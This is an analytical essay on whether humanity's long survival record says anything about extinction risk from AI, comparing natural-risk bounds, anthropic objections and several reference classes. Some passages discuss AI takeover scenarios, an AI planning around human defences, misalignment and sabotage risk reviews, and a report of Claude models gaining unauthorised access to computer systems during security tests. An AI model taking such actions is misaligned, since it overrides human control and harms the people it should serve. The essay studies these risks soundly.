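# Humanity's survival record and the risk of extinction from AI

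## What does humanity's survival record show?

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years and has survived asteroid strikes, ice ages and volcanic eruptions that darkened the sky. Some researchers now think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. A natural reply is that a species that has lasted this long is unlikely to die out soon, from AI or anything else. Does humanity's survival record support this reply?

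The reply is a forecast from past cases. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among past cases of a given kind, and the reference class is the set of cases used to calculate it. A forecaster who takes the outside view relies on the record of similar cases without modelling the case at hand, while one who takes the inside view reasons about the causes and details of the case itself.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who coined the last two terms with Amos Tversky, learned the difference while working on a school textbook. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, he recalls that his team expected to finish a draft in about two years. He then asked their curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year forecast a fluke, but he defends the outside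 view on general grounds, provided the forecaster chooses the reference class properly. Similar textbook projects are easy enough to find, but nobody has a record of past human extinctions to use as a reference class.

Humanity's long survival suggests that its risk of extinction has been low. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, gave the simplest form of this argument in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). If the risk were 1% per century, the chance of surviving one century would be 0.99, and the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be 0.99^2000, or about 2 in a billion, so either humanity has been extremely lucky or the risk was well below 1%.

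Ord puts the risk of human extinction from natural causes below about 1 in 2,000 per century. If the risk were exactly 1 in 2,000, humanity would have had about a 37% chance of surviving its roughly 2,000 centuries so far. Surviving that long would not have required unusual luck, so his figure is closer to a best guess than to a firm upper limit. Ord also uses the term "existential risk", which covers both extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. The survival record bears most directly on extinction.

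### From survival time to a bound

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) set out the full argument in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. The paper covers natural risk, meaning dangers that earlier humans also faced and that have stayed constant or declined, such as asteroid impact. It uses humanity's survival time because this reflects every natural danger at once, including those nobody has thought of. Researchers can't measure the extinction rate by counting human extinctions, because there have been none. Adding up the known hazards is also unreliable, because the list may be incomplete, and scientists found many of the hazards on it only in the last hundred years.

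Their model has one unknown, the extinction rate per year, μ, which it assumes is constant. This is a simplification, but it fits fossil evidence on how long species and larger groups last fairly well. Under a constant rate, the chance that a species is still alive after *t* years is e^(−μt). Since *t* is known, they try different values of μ and calculate how probable survival to the present would have been under each. This probability is the likelihood of that rate. They then compare it with the likelihood of a rate near zero, one in 100 million per year, at which humans would almost certainly have survived, to get the relative likelihood.

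The relative likelihood falls to 0.1 when μt reaches about 2.3. Dividing 2.3 by 200,000 years gives a rate of 1 in 87,000 per year, or about 0.11% per century. Any higher rate makes the record less than a tenth as probable as a near-zero rate does. The relative likelihood falls to one in a million when μt reaches about 13.8, which gives a bound of roughly 1 in 14,000 per year.

| Starting point of the record | Length (years) | Annual bound at relative likelihood 0.1 | Annual bound at one in a million |
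|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Early *Homo sapiens* fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The starting dates are conservative. Vidal, Lane and colleagues (2022), in *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa*, traced volcanic ash above the Ethiopian fossils to an eruption 233,000 years ago, give or take 22,000, so the fossils must be older than the eruption. The genus may also be older than two million years. *Fossils from Mille-Logya, Afar, Ethiopia, elucidate the link between Pliocene environmental changes* describes *Homo* remains from a site between 2.9 and 2.4 million years old.

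The bottom row of the table also depends on a choice to count the whole genus *Homo* rather than one species. A genus survives as long as any one of its species does, and several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years. The longer record therefore limits the extinction rate for the whole lineage. The 200,000-year figure is better suited to estimating the rate for a single species, *Homo sapiens*.

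Each of these numbers is a likelihood, meaning the chance of the record given a particular rate, not the probability that the true rate lies above the bound. Estimating that probability also requires a prior, a view of how plausible each rate was before looking at the record. Suppose someone began by thinking a rate of 1 in 87,000 ten times as plausible as a near-zero one. The record favours the near-zero rate tenfold, so that person ends up at even odds. The philosopher Teruji Thomas makes the same point about the strictest 200,000-year bound in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), noting that someone whose prior strongly favoured high rates might still end up confident that the true rate exceeds the bound.

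If every rate counts as equally plausible in advance, the probability that μ exceeds a given rate equals the chance of surviving 200,000 years at that rate. For 1 in 87,000, both are 10%. That prior already favors high rates, since it gives the range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 ten times the weight of the range just below it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call it "almost guaranteed" that the annual risk is below 1 in 14,000. The chance of surviving this long at that rate is about one in a million, so only a prior weighted very heavily toward high rates could outweigh the evidence. At 1 in 87,000 the chance is one in ten, which an ordinary prior can outweigh.

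### Checks against other species and known hazards

If the bound is correct, species similar to humans should not die out at a much higher rate than it allows, and disasters capable of killing everyone should not happen more often than that. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked both predictions. The highest estimate they cite for mammals, a median from fossil data, is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year for a typical species. Other estimates are lower, down to 0.023 per million from molecular family trees, a method that has critics. All are well below 1 in 87,000 per year. Humans may also be safer than a typical mammal because they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything.

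Hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) have fared somewhat worse than mammals in general. The median species lasted about 620,000 years according to the raw fossil evidence, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in it, and *Homo sapiens* probably drove some of the others to extinction. These lifespans are still comfortably consistent with the 200,000-year bound. The comparison with mammals gives less support to the figure for the whole genus, because the highest mammal estimate is above 1 in 870,000.

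Asteroids at least 5 km across strike about once in 6 million years. Flood basalts, vast outpourings of lava that geologists link to some mass extinctions, occur once every 20 to 30 million years. Mass extinctions are about as rare, with 18 in the past 541 million years, counting the lesser ones as well as the five major ones.

Volcanic eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen about every 17,000 years, by one estimate, so the 1 in 87,000 bound can hold only if some of them leave survivors. Humans survived the most severe eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. Researchers still dispute whether it cut the human population sharply elsewhere. It did not come close to wiping out most other great apes, which makes it less plausible that humans only narrowly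 survived.

### The survivorship objection

Only survivors can examine humanity's survival record, so anyone who examines it will find that humanity has survived. This bias is called an observation selection effect. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) quantifies it using a catastrophe that has a 50% chance of happening in some period and, if it happens, a 10% chance of leaving humanity alive. Half of all possible histories contain no catastrophe, and another 5% contain one with survivors. The catastrophe therefore appears in only 1 in 11 of the histories that anyone can look back on, so a 50% risk looks like a 9% risk, too low by a factor of 5.5. The error grows without limit as the chance of survival shrinks. The paper concludes that people should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for events certain to kill everyone. Extinction by definition leaves no survivors,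 so on this view 200,000 years of survival might provide no evidence about its risk.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the worry by adding a second event to their model, the point at which humans become able to study their own past through language, writing or science. They then calculated how probable a 200,000-year record is, given that observers arose. If the event has a constant chance of happening each year, the correction is small however low that chance is. The bound at relative likelihood 0.1 loosens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, and the stricter bound changes by a factor of only 1.2.

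Where extinction is frequent, the few lineages that produce observers do so quickly. With an extinction rate of 1 in 1,000 per year and a step that normally takes a million years, the lucky observers would appear after about 1,000 years and look back on a short record, unlike the long record humans have.

This defence fails if observers could hardly have arisen early. Suppose the step takes a fixed 200,000 years. Every observer would then find that their species had survived at least that long, however great the danger was, and could learn nothing about the danger from it. The authors reject this case because it demands too much certainty. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, they estimate the chance of lasting long enough to produce observers at 1 in 200 million (their formula gives nearer 1 in 500 million). They argue that anyone willing to believe in luck of that order should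 not consider it even less likely that science could have emerged within ten thousand years of the first modern humans. They also cite art and advanced tools in Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is rather weak evidence about how early science could have emerged, but the argument about luck does not depend on it.

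Thomas thinks the correction was unnecessary. People know that humans have lasted 200,000 years and became observers within that time, not just that observers arose at some point. The probability of all this is e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that a species surviving so long produces observers by then. The second factor is the same at every extinction rate, so it cancels when rates are compared and the original bounds still hold, even if becoming observers takes a fixed time. A Martian whose existence never depended on luck on Earth would treat long human survival as ordinary evidence of low risk, and Thomas argues that a human who knows the same facts should do the same. Thomas concedes that part of this case rests on a disputed view of how people should reason from their own existence. The dispute makes little difference here, because unless early observers were nearly impossible, the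 bound is at worst about twice as loose as it first looked.

### Which risks the bound covers

Far more importantly, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say the bound applies only to risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Most natural hazards plausibly meet this condition. Ord points out that humans lived only in Africa for about 130,000 of the past 200,000 years, but now live on many continents and have more kinds of crops and better technology to fall back on.

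Modern life has made some natural hazards worse. Travel spreads disease, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The bound is still partly useful for these hazards. If natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction, modern conditions must have multiplied the natural risk at least 14-fold on the most cautious bound, or 870-fold on the tightest.

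Anthropogenic risks are dangers that human activity has created or greatly increased, such as nuclear war, and Ord and Bostrom count advanced AI among them. A wholly new danger has no earlier rate to multiply. If μ has varied, the calculation limits only its average over the whole period, and a recent jump barely changes that average. Suppose a danger with a 10% chance per century of killing everyone had been present from the start. The chance of surviving it for 2,000 centuries would be a decimal point followed by 91 zeros and a 3. If the same danger had appeared only a hundred years ago, the chance of surviving it so far would be 90%, so humanity's 200,000 years of survival would be only weak evidence that the danger doesn't exist.

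## Why would the record not cover AI?

For nearly all of the past 200,000 years, nobody had a technology that could have killed everyone. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that there were probably no significant existential risks until the middle of the twentieth century, apart from a very rare comet or asteroid impact. People learned to cope with wild animals, epidemics and wars by trial and error, because these happened many times and left survivors. Trial and error does not work for existential catastrophes because they allow no second attempt, and most of the serious ones have no precedent.

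By 2013 Bostrom was applying the point directly to humanity's long survival. He found that record reassuring only about natural dangers. He described new technologies as "threats we have no track record of surviving", and he did not think humanity's longevity gave strong grounds for optimism about them.

Bostrom also did not think that a risk is negligible just because it is hard to quantify. A cave that happens to be empty is still unsafe for someone who can't tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but nobody was sure of that at the time, so Bostrom counts the test as the first human-made existential risk. This reasoning supports caution under uncertainty, but it does not help estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

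Ord's version of the argument starts with the probability a person first gives to each way humanity could end. Asteroid impacts look violent enough to cause extinction, but humanity's long survival lowers the probability that they will. No similar evidence lowers the probability for a new danger, so it stays the same. In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord added that this "doesn't show that the anthropogenic risks are high". Someone who first gave AI a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity could accept the whole argument and keep that figure.

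Ord's own figure is far higher. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimates the risk over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes combined and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, roughly AI whose goals conflict with human values. Both estimates are of existential catastrophe, not of extinction alone. The survival record supports the estimate for natural risks, but the AI estimate is a judgement that doesn't rest on that record. In the interview, he explained it as a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future.

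Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so the AI figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the book, finds even this range surprisingly narrow for such a subject. It also points out that the scope of the AI figure is unclear, because Ord concentrates on an AI system seizing control but also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power to AI.

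In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had "moved that far". He thought some developments had lowered the risk from AI and others had raised it. The leading systems were now language models, which are not inherently agents pursuing goals and which learn a great deal about human values from text. Governments were also taking the danger more seriously. But the largest technology companies had begun racing each other.

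When Wiblin interviewed him again in July 2026, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to. This is hard to reconcile with the first of his two factors from 2020, because if the chance of such AI is 50% by 2038, it should be well above 50% over a full century. If he still puts the chance of losing control at 20%, the product would exceed 1 in 10, though he may now think humanity would handle the transition better.

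### What a short record can rule out

Splitting the extinction rate into an old part and a new part shows which of them the survival record limits. Let μ₁ be the yearly rate from natural dangers, present for 200,000 years, and μ₂ the yearly rate from some danger that has existed for only *s* years. If both rates are constant while the dangers exist, the chance of surviving to the present is

e^(−(200,000 × μ₁ + *s* × μ₂))

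The formula multiplies μ₁ by 200,000, so even a small μ₁ makes humanity's survival so far improbable. It multiplies μ₂ only by *s*, which for nuclear weapons is 81, the number of years since 1945. If no AI system has yet been capable of killing everyone, *s* is zero for AI, and μ₂ has no effect on the probability that humanity would have survived so far.

| Constant risk per century | Chance of surviving 2,000 centuries | Chance of surviving 81 years | Chance of surviving zero years |
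|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 82% | 99.99% | 100% |
| 1% | 2 in a billion | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | about 3 × 10^−92 | 92% | 100% |
| 50% | about 10^−602 | 57% | 100% |

If the risk of extinction since 1945 had been 50% per century, humanity would still have had a 57% chance of surviving until now. Someone who at first thought that rate and a near-zero rate equally plausible should now give them probabilities of about 36% and 64%. Under the looser standard used for the 200,000-year record, a relative likelihood of 0.1, survival since 1945 excludes only rates above about 2.8% per year, or about 94% per century.

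The risk from a new danger can therefore be far above the bounds on natural risk without making humanity's survival surprising. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, the risk of extinction that year would still have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. At a risk of 1 in 3,000, humanity would survive such a year 2,999 times out of 3,000.

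### Does survival show general resilience?

The formula treats the old and new rates as unrelated, which may be wrong. A species can last a long time because disasters are rare or because it is good at withstanding them. The rarity of asteroid strikes isn't evidence that the risk from AI is low, but an ability to withstand disasters might be. Ord said in 2020 that he hadn't thought about this much while writing the book, and he partly conceded the point, saying that the risk from human-made dangers might be "a bit lower" than it would otherwise seem.

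Humanity's survival is better evidence of resilience to some hazards than to others. Asteroids at least 5 km across strike so rarely that humans have probably never faced one, so the survival record is weak evidence of how they would cope. The record is more informative about very large volcanic eruptions. Ord puts the chance of one at about 1 in 200 per century, which implies about ten in the past 2,000 centuries. If each had had a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all ten would have been about 11%, so the risk from each was probably lower. Ord's estimates imply that only about 1 in 50 such eruptions would cause an existential catastrophe.

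This resilience carries over to a new danger only to the extent that the danger resembles the old ones. Even climate change is an imperfect match. Humans have lived through ice ages and the warming that followed, but Ord notes that this experience covers temperatures from much colder than today's up to today's, and none hotter.

AI is an even worse match because it could respond to what people do. Living on several continents and eating many kinds of food helps against a volcanic winter, which can't adapt to how people survive it. Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics over the next century at 1 in 10,000 and the risk from engineered ones at 1 in 30, which shows how much he thinks intent can matter. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and favours deadliness only as far as it helps them spread, whereas someone designing a weapon may be trying to kill as many people as possible.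 An AI with the goal of removing humans could likewise plan around their defences.

An AI might not need to be hostile to cause human extinction. Bostrom imagined people asking a superintelligent system to solve a mathematical problem, and the system turning all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device to do it. Being spread across several continents would not protect people from that.

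The closest precedent in the fossil record for meeting a more capable rival is other human species' encounter with *Homo sapiens*, which may have driven some of them to extinction. If so, their long record of surviving natural hazards didn't save them from a competitor. The analogy is loose, since they didn't build *Homo sapiens* and had no chance to decide how it would behave.

Resilience should still help if AI contributed to a war or an epidemic that left scattered groups of survivors, but it would help much less if AI took control and people lived on with no say over their future. That second outcome would be an existential catastrophe but not an extinction, so resilience is a better reason to lower an estimate of extinction risk than to lower Ord's 1 in 10 for existential catastrophe.

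### Old dangers that humans have made worse

The argument also depends on separating natural dangers from human-made ones, and pandemics are hard to classify. People now travel more and live closer together, but they also have antibiotics and understand how disease spreads. Ord doesn't class even naturally arising pandemics as natural risks, because human activity may have made them more dangerous. He counts a danger as natural only if the survival argument applies to it. This makes the division less arbitrary, but it also means that calling a danger "natural" adds no evidence that it is small.

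When a danger is hard to classify as natural or human-made, it is more useful to ask how much the risk has grown. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do this for disease by calculating how far modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk, so they don't need to decide whether a pandemic is natural. They add that if the risk from a natural danger is now more than twice their upper bound, most of it must come from human activity.

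The same method can test the idea that AI would kill people mainly by making an old danger such as disease worse. A 10% chance of extinction per century is about 1 in 950 per year. To create that much risk by worsening old dangers, AI would have to multiply the natural risk at least 15-fold on the most cautious bound, or about 900-fold on the tightest. Anyone who doubts that AI could do this has a reason to expect less risk from that route. Ord evidently thinks large multiples are possible, since his estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times his estimate for natural ones. The calculation does not apply to an AI takeover.

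### AI's own record

AI systems already exist, so perhaps the exposure time for AI shouldn't be zero, and none of them has caused a catastrophe on anything like this scale. But even if today's systems are counted as fully dangerous, this record is too short to be much evidence of safety. The chatbot ChatGPT came out four years ago, and a constant extinction risk of 50% per century would leave a 97% chance of surviving four years.

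The reason for the good record matters more than its length. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's argument that its Claude models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend. The reviewers, from the evaluation group METR, agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or training had made them safe. They didn't think Anthropic's report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly light and based only on that report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

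If AI has been safe so far because it is weak, its record is a poor guide to how safe stronger systems will be, just as keeping a lion cub for six months without injury teaches a family little about living with an adult lion.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the ones it covers, but acknowledges that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. The argument has some force when each model is only slightly more capable than the last. It is much weaker for a system able to overpower humanity, which would not have the limited capabilities that METR's reviewers thought were keeping the risk from today's models low.

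*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models in summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". A year later Anthropic called it "low". The two labels may not be strictly comparable, but one would expect such a change if the models were becoming more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a separate danger, from AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July 2026 models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

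Smaller failures might eventually provide better evidence. Bostrom notes that impacts by small meteors help researchers estimate the risk from large ones. This works because astronomers know roughly how the frequency of impacts falls as their size increases. AI has had small failures too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. But nobody has established how the frequency of minor AI incidents relates to that of catastrophic ones.

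## Which other reference classes could AI belong to?

If humanity's long survival is weak evidence about AI, a forecaster who wants a base rate must take it from some other set of past cases. AI arguably belongs to at least two other reference classes. One is new technologies, none of which has killed everyone. Another is encounters between animals and a more capable species, and many of those animals are now extinct.

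Any event belongs to many classes, its apparent probability changes with the class, and the data don't determine which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A smoker who runs marathons has one life expectancy as a smoker and another as a marathon runner. An insurer can narrow the class to smokers who run marathons, but if it keeps narrowing, too few people will remain to give a reliable rate. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that versions of the problem affect other accounts of probability as well as those that define it as a frequency.

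*Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a 2025 paper in the philosophy of science, argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone estimating many probabilities at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. That limit applies to the arrival of AI that surpasses people, which is an individual case.

### Past technologies

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for turning a record without disasters into a probability. After *n* cases without a disaster, the chance of disaster in the next case is 1/(*n* + 2). The rule assumes that each case has the same unknown chance *p* of disaster, and that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally plausible in advance. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* safe cases in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Averaging all the values of *p*, with each weighted by this chance, gives 1/(*n* + 2).

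If there have been 100 major technologies since the beginning of agriculture, none of which has killed everyone, the rule gives a probability of 1/102, or about 1%, that the next one will. If we count only technologies that people seriously thought could kill everyone, and there have been three, the rule gives 1/5, or 20%, which is about twenty times as high.

The rule assumes that past cases were independent, that each carried the same risk, and that AI carries that risk too. It also assumes that all rates are equally plausible at the start, which matters a great deal when there are few cases. With no cases, the rule gives 50%, so the 20% after three cases still depends heavily on the starting assumption. Some of the cases also aren't over. Nuclear weapons haven't killed everyone in 81 years, but they still exist, so it is too early to count them as safe.

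Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), starts from a different assumption, which gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1. His version of the rule, 1/(2*n* + 2), would give about 0.5% for 100 technologies and 12.5% for three. He searched a timeline of inventions for those that might have looked capable of causing something like extinction. Counting each invention separately gave a 0.5% chance of extinction within ten years of the next such invention. Grouping them into about ten categories gave 4.5%.

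Ten safe cases rule out very little, because even if the true rate were 37% per category, the chance of surviving all ten would be 1%. Freitas-Groff still expects his technology figures to be too high, because they ignore all other evidence about how hard it is to kill everyone.

The best reason to use inventions as the reference class is that AI plainly belongs to it. People have feared many earlier inventions and then learned to live with them. In his main objection, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody seems to have drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he doesn't think people have been especially careful or wise about what they invent.

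If black balls were common in the urn, people would probably have drawn one by now. If one ball in ten were black, the chance of drawing 100 balls without a black one would be about 1 in 38,000, although if one in a hundred were black, it would be 37%. The safe record is therefore evidence about the kinds of invention people have made so far. It is much weaker evidence about inventions that only recent science has made possible, because people couldn't draw those balls before.

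The record also looks safer for some societies than for others. Bostrom points out that inventions made elsewhere have destroyed civilisations, such as the technology that let Europeans cross oceans and use force on the other side. Those disasters fell well short of human extinction, but they are a reason not to infer that inventions are harmless from the claim that none has ever destroyed its inventors.

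### Failed predictions of doom

People have predicted the end of the world many times, and it has not ended. In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned about the dangers of AI. In its introduction to Cowen's *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), The Free Press asked whether Hinton would be remembered alongside the people who said the typewriter would ruin romance.

The idea behind this class is sensible. Someone can find an argument for catastrophe convincing and still notice that similar arguments convinced earlier people, who were wrong. In *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, Zucker accepts that most predicted catastrophes don't happen and that, on most days, it is reasonable to expect things to continue roughly as they were. He thinks this default fails when there is no relevant historical comparison.

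Past predictions of human extinction have all failed, but most of those based on scripture or the path of a comet never described a real danger, so they can't be counted as dangers that humanity survived. Their failure shows that those prophets were unreliable, but it is little evidence against a warning that rests on different reasons. The usual objection to citing these failures is that survivors can only ever have seen predictions of extinction fail. As with the 200,000-year record, this doesn't make survival worthless as evidence.

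Warnings of smaller disasters are a better test, because people are around afterwards whether or not the disaster happens. Some of these warnings were right. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten (2023), Scott Alexander recalls doctors telling people to relax because there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between humans, when nobody had yet done the studies.

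A narrower version of the argument counts only warnings about AI. A comment on Astral Codex Ten quotes the argument that safety advocates worried about AIs of 10^23 FLOPs (a measure of computation), then about AIs of 10^24, and each time they turned out to be safe. As with AI's safety record in general, the harmlessness of weak systems is poor evidence that much stronger ones will be safe.

### More capable species

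Alexander shows that a different reference class can easily give the opposite base rate. In response to the claim that none of a hundred major inventions has caused human extinction, he points to about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent hominin replaced its predecessor, which would give a base rate of about 100%. He offers this as a counterexample, and the count is unreliable because in some of these cases the older species may have evolved into the newer one.

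A more careful argument for the class is that many arguments about AI risk are about intelligence itself. In these arguments, a sufficiently capable agent will tend to acquire resources, whatever its goals, and will have little reason to leave them to others. If that is true of intelligence in general, it should have been true of intelligent animals. Bostrom's example is the gorilla, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas.

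Freitas-Groff looked at what humans did to other large animals. About half of megafauna species and two-thirds of megafauna genera died out shortly after humans arrived. Losses were 62% to 80% in the Americas and Australia, where humans appeared suddenly, and 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans and their relatives for much longer. He sees a possible parallel with fast and slow arrivals of advanced AI. Researchers still disagree about how much of the loss a changing climate caused.

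Humans may be an exception among clever animals. Freitas-Groff knows of no other living ape that has driven species to extinction, so he also divides the human figure of 50% by the eight species of great ape, which gives about 6%, and by the roughly 450 species of primate, which gives about 0.1%. Whether to divide depends on what made humans dangerous. If being cleverer than neighbouring species is enough, the harmless apes belong in the count. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled whether mice survive. If the danger begins only above some threshold that humans alone have crossed, humans are the only member of the class and dividing by 450 makes no sense.

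The main objection is that people design and train AI. Mammoths had no influence over how humans evolved, while developers can choose what an AI system learns from, test it and decline to release it. Freitas-Groff accepts that this could make his species figures too high, but if anything he leans towards thinking they are too low. He expects a newcomer's absolute intelligence to matter as well as its lead over others, especially if AI can improve itself. Designing AI helps only to the extent that developers can give a system the goals they intend, and METR's reviewers did not think Anthropic had come close to ruling out misalignment even in this year's models.

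Most mammal species that humans have encountered, including gorillas, still exist, but humans largely determine the conditions under which they survive. This reference class is therefore better evidence that a less capable species loses control of its future than that it dies out.

### Combining the classes

Freitas-Groff went further than anyone before him in trying to quantify such comparisons for superhuman AI. He calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and means the results as priors that people should adjust based on other arguments. Besides technologies and species, he used known extinction threats (such as asteroids and biological weapons), harm from AI systems so far, and defects in cars, drugs and meat.

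| Reference class | Weighted average chance of extinction within 50 years | Highest estimate in the class |
|---|---|---|
| More capable species | 6.7% | 67% |
| Past technologies | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Defective products | 2.3% | 59% |
| Harm from AI so far | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% | 0.06% |

The rows differ greatly in quality. The 59% for products is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within 50 years, and a recall is far less severe than human extinction. Freitas-Groff estimated the chance that an AI incident kills eight billion people by extrapolating from a small number of recorded deaths, and none of the curves he tried fitted the data properly. The risks from known threats are easier to estimate, but he expects those estimates to be too low for AI, because an AI might try to kill people and an asteroid doesn't.

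For the species row, he also had to decide how quickly AI would act. He gave half the weight to the assumption that AI would match in fifty years everything humans have done to other animals, and half to the assumption that it would move at the speed of a biological species and cause almost no extinctions in that time.

Freitas-Groff then combined the rows, giving most weight to more capable species, somewhat less to known extinction threats and far less to the rest. An ordinary weighted average gives about a 4% chance of human extinction from AI by 2070. With the same data and weights, a geometric average, which very small values pull down much further, gives about 0.03%. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while their geometric average is 0.1%. Across different ways of interpreting and combining the classes, his priors run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

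His priors for AI control are much higher. He estimates that AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to humans, with an arithmetic mean of 16% and a geometric mean of 26%. The 26% looks like a mistake, because the geometric method gives 0.8% for the first ten years and 3.3% in the long run, and the fifty-year figure should lie between them. The 16% is still about four times the matching figure for extinction.

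The estimates draw on the share of land that humans use, the share of assets that corporations and governments hold, and the share of work that machines could do. Control in this sense isn't necessarily a catastrophe. People might be better off if AI ran much of the economy, provided they could still change their minds about it. A 16% share of resources is also not a 16% chance of a takeover. The comparison supports a narrower point, that capable newcomers have often gained power in the past but have wiped everyone else out far less often.

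Freitas-Groff concludes that the reference classes are consistent with estimates of existential risk in the single digits or low double digits of percent, and that much higher estimates have to rely heavily on the megafauna. That seems fair, but a range this wide leaves most of the disagreement unresolved.

### The view that no class fits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, don't think the record of normal technologies supplies a probability of extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they place forecasts on a spectrum according to how much they depend on the choice of past cases. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, which is good enough for insurance. The choice matters more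 for political events, such as a country leaving the euro, and even more for extinction from AI. They think past breakthroughs and disasters offer qualitative lessons, but argue that extinct animals and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

This goes a little too far. Animal extinctions are at least weak evidence about what happens once a far more capable agent exists, though not about whether anyone will build such a system. Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing when they say the evidence is too weak to justify a particular number.

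They also doubt that a forecaster's track record can help in judging her estimate of extinction risk. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a second is identical except that she never gives a figure below 1%. The second would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she was worse under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. Someone could therefore have an excellent record on elections and wars while exaggerating the risk of extinction ten-thousandfold.

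Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such estimates, and should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, and asked why policies shouldn't have to work in that case too. Their essay's claim that restrictions would probably increase existential risk is also a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle for governments, but it does not make extinction less likely.

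Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, finds a similar difficulty in a model that uses no reference class at all. In the model, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, humanity survives if any one of four safeguards works:

- technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- people ban the research;
- powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity;
- people can detect and disable AI that lacks such goals.

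Someone with no idea whether these four safeguards would work might give each a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. The chance of destruction is then 0.5^4, or 6.25%. Adding a fifth safeguard for any ways of surviving that nobody has thought of halves the figure to about 3.1%, while adding four safeguards for them instead cuts it to 0.39%. Some ways of overseeing AI would rely on well-behaved AI, and allowing for this raises the original 6.25% to 9.4%. Grossi argues that unknown possibilities leave no sensible basis for a number, or even a range. The example shows why, since a probability based on ignorance depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, much as a base rate depends on the reference class.

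### Does ignorance favour low risk?

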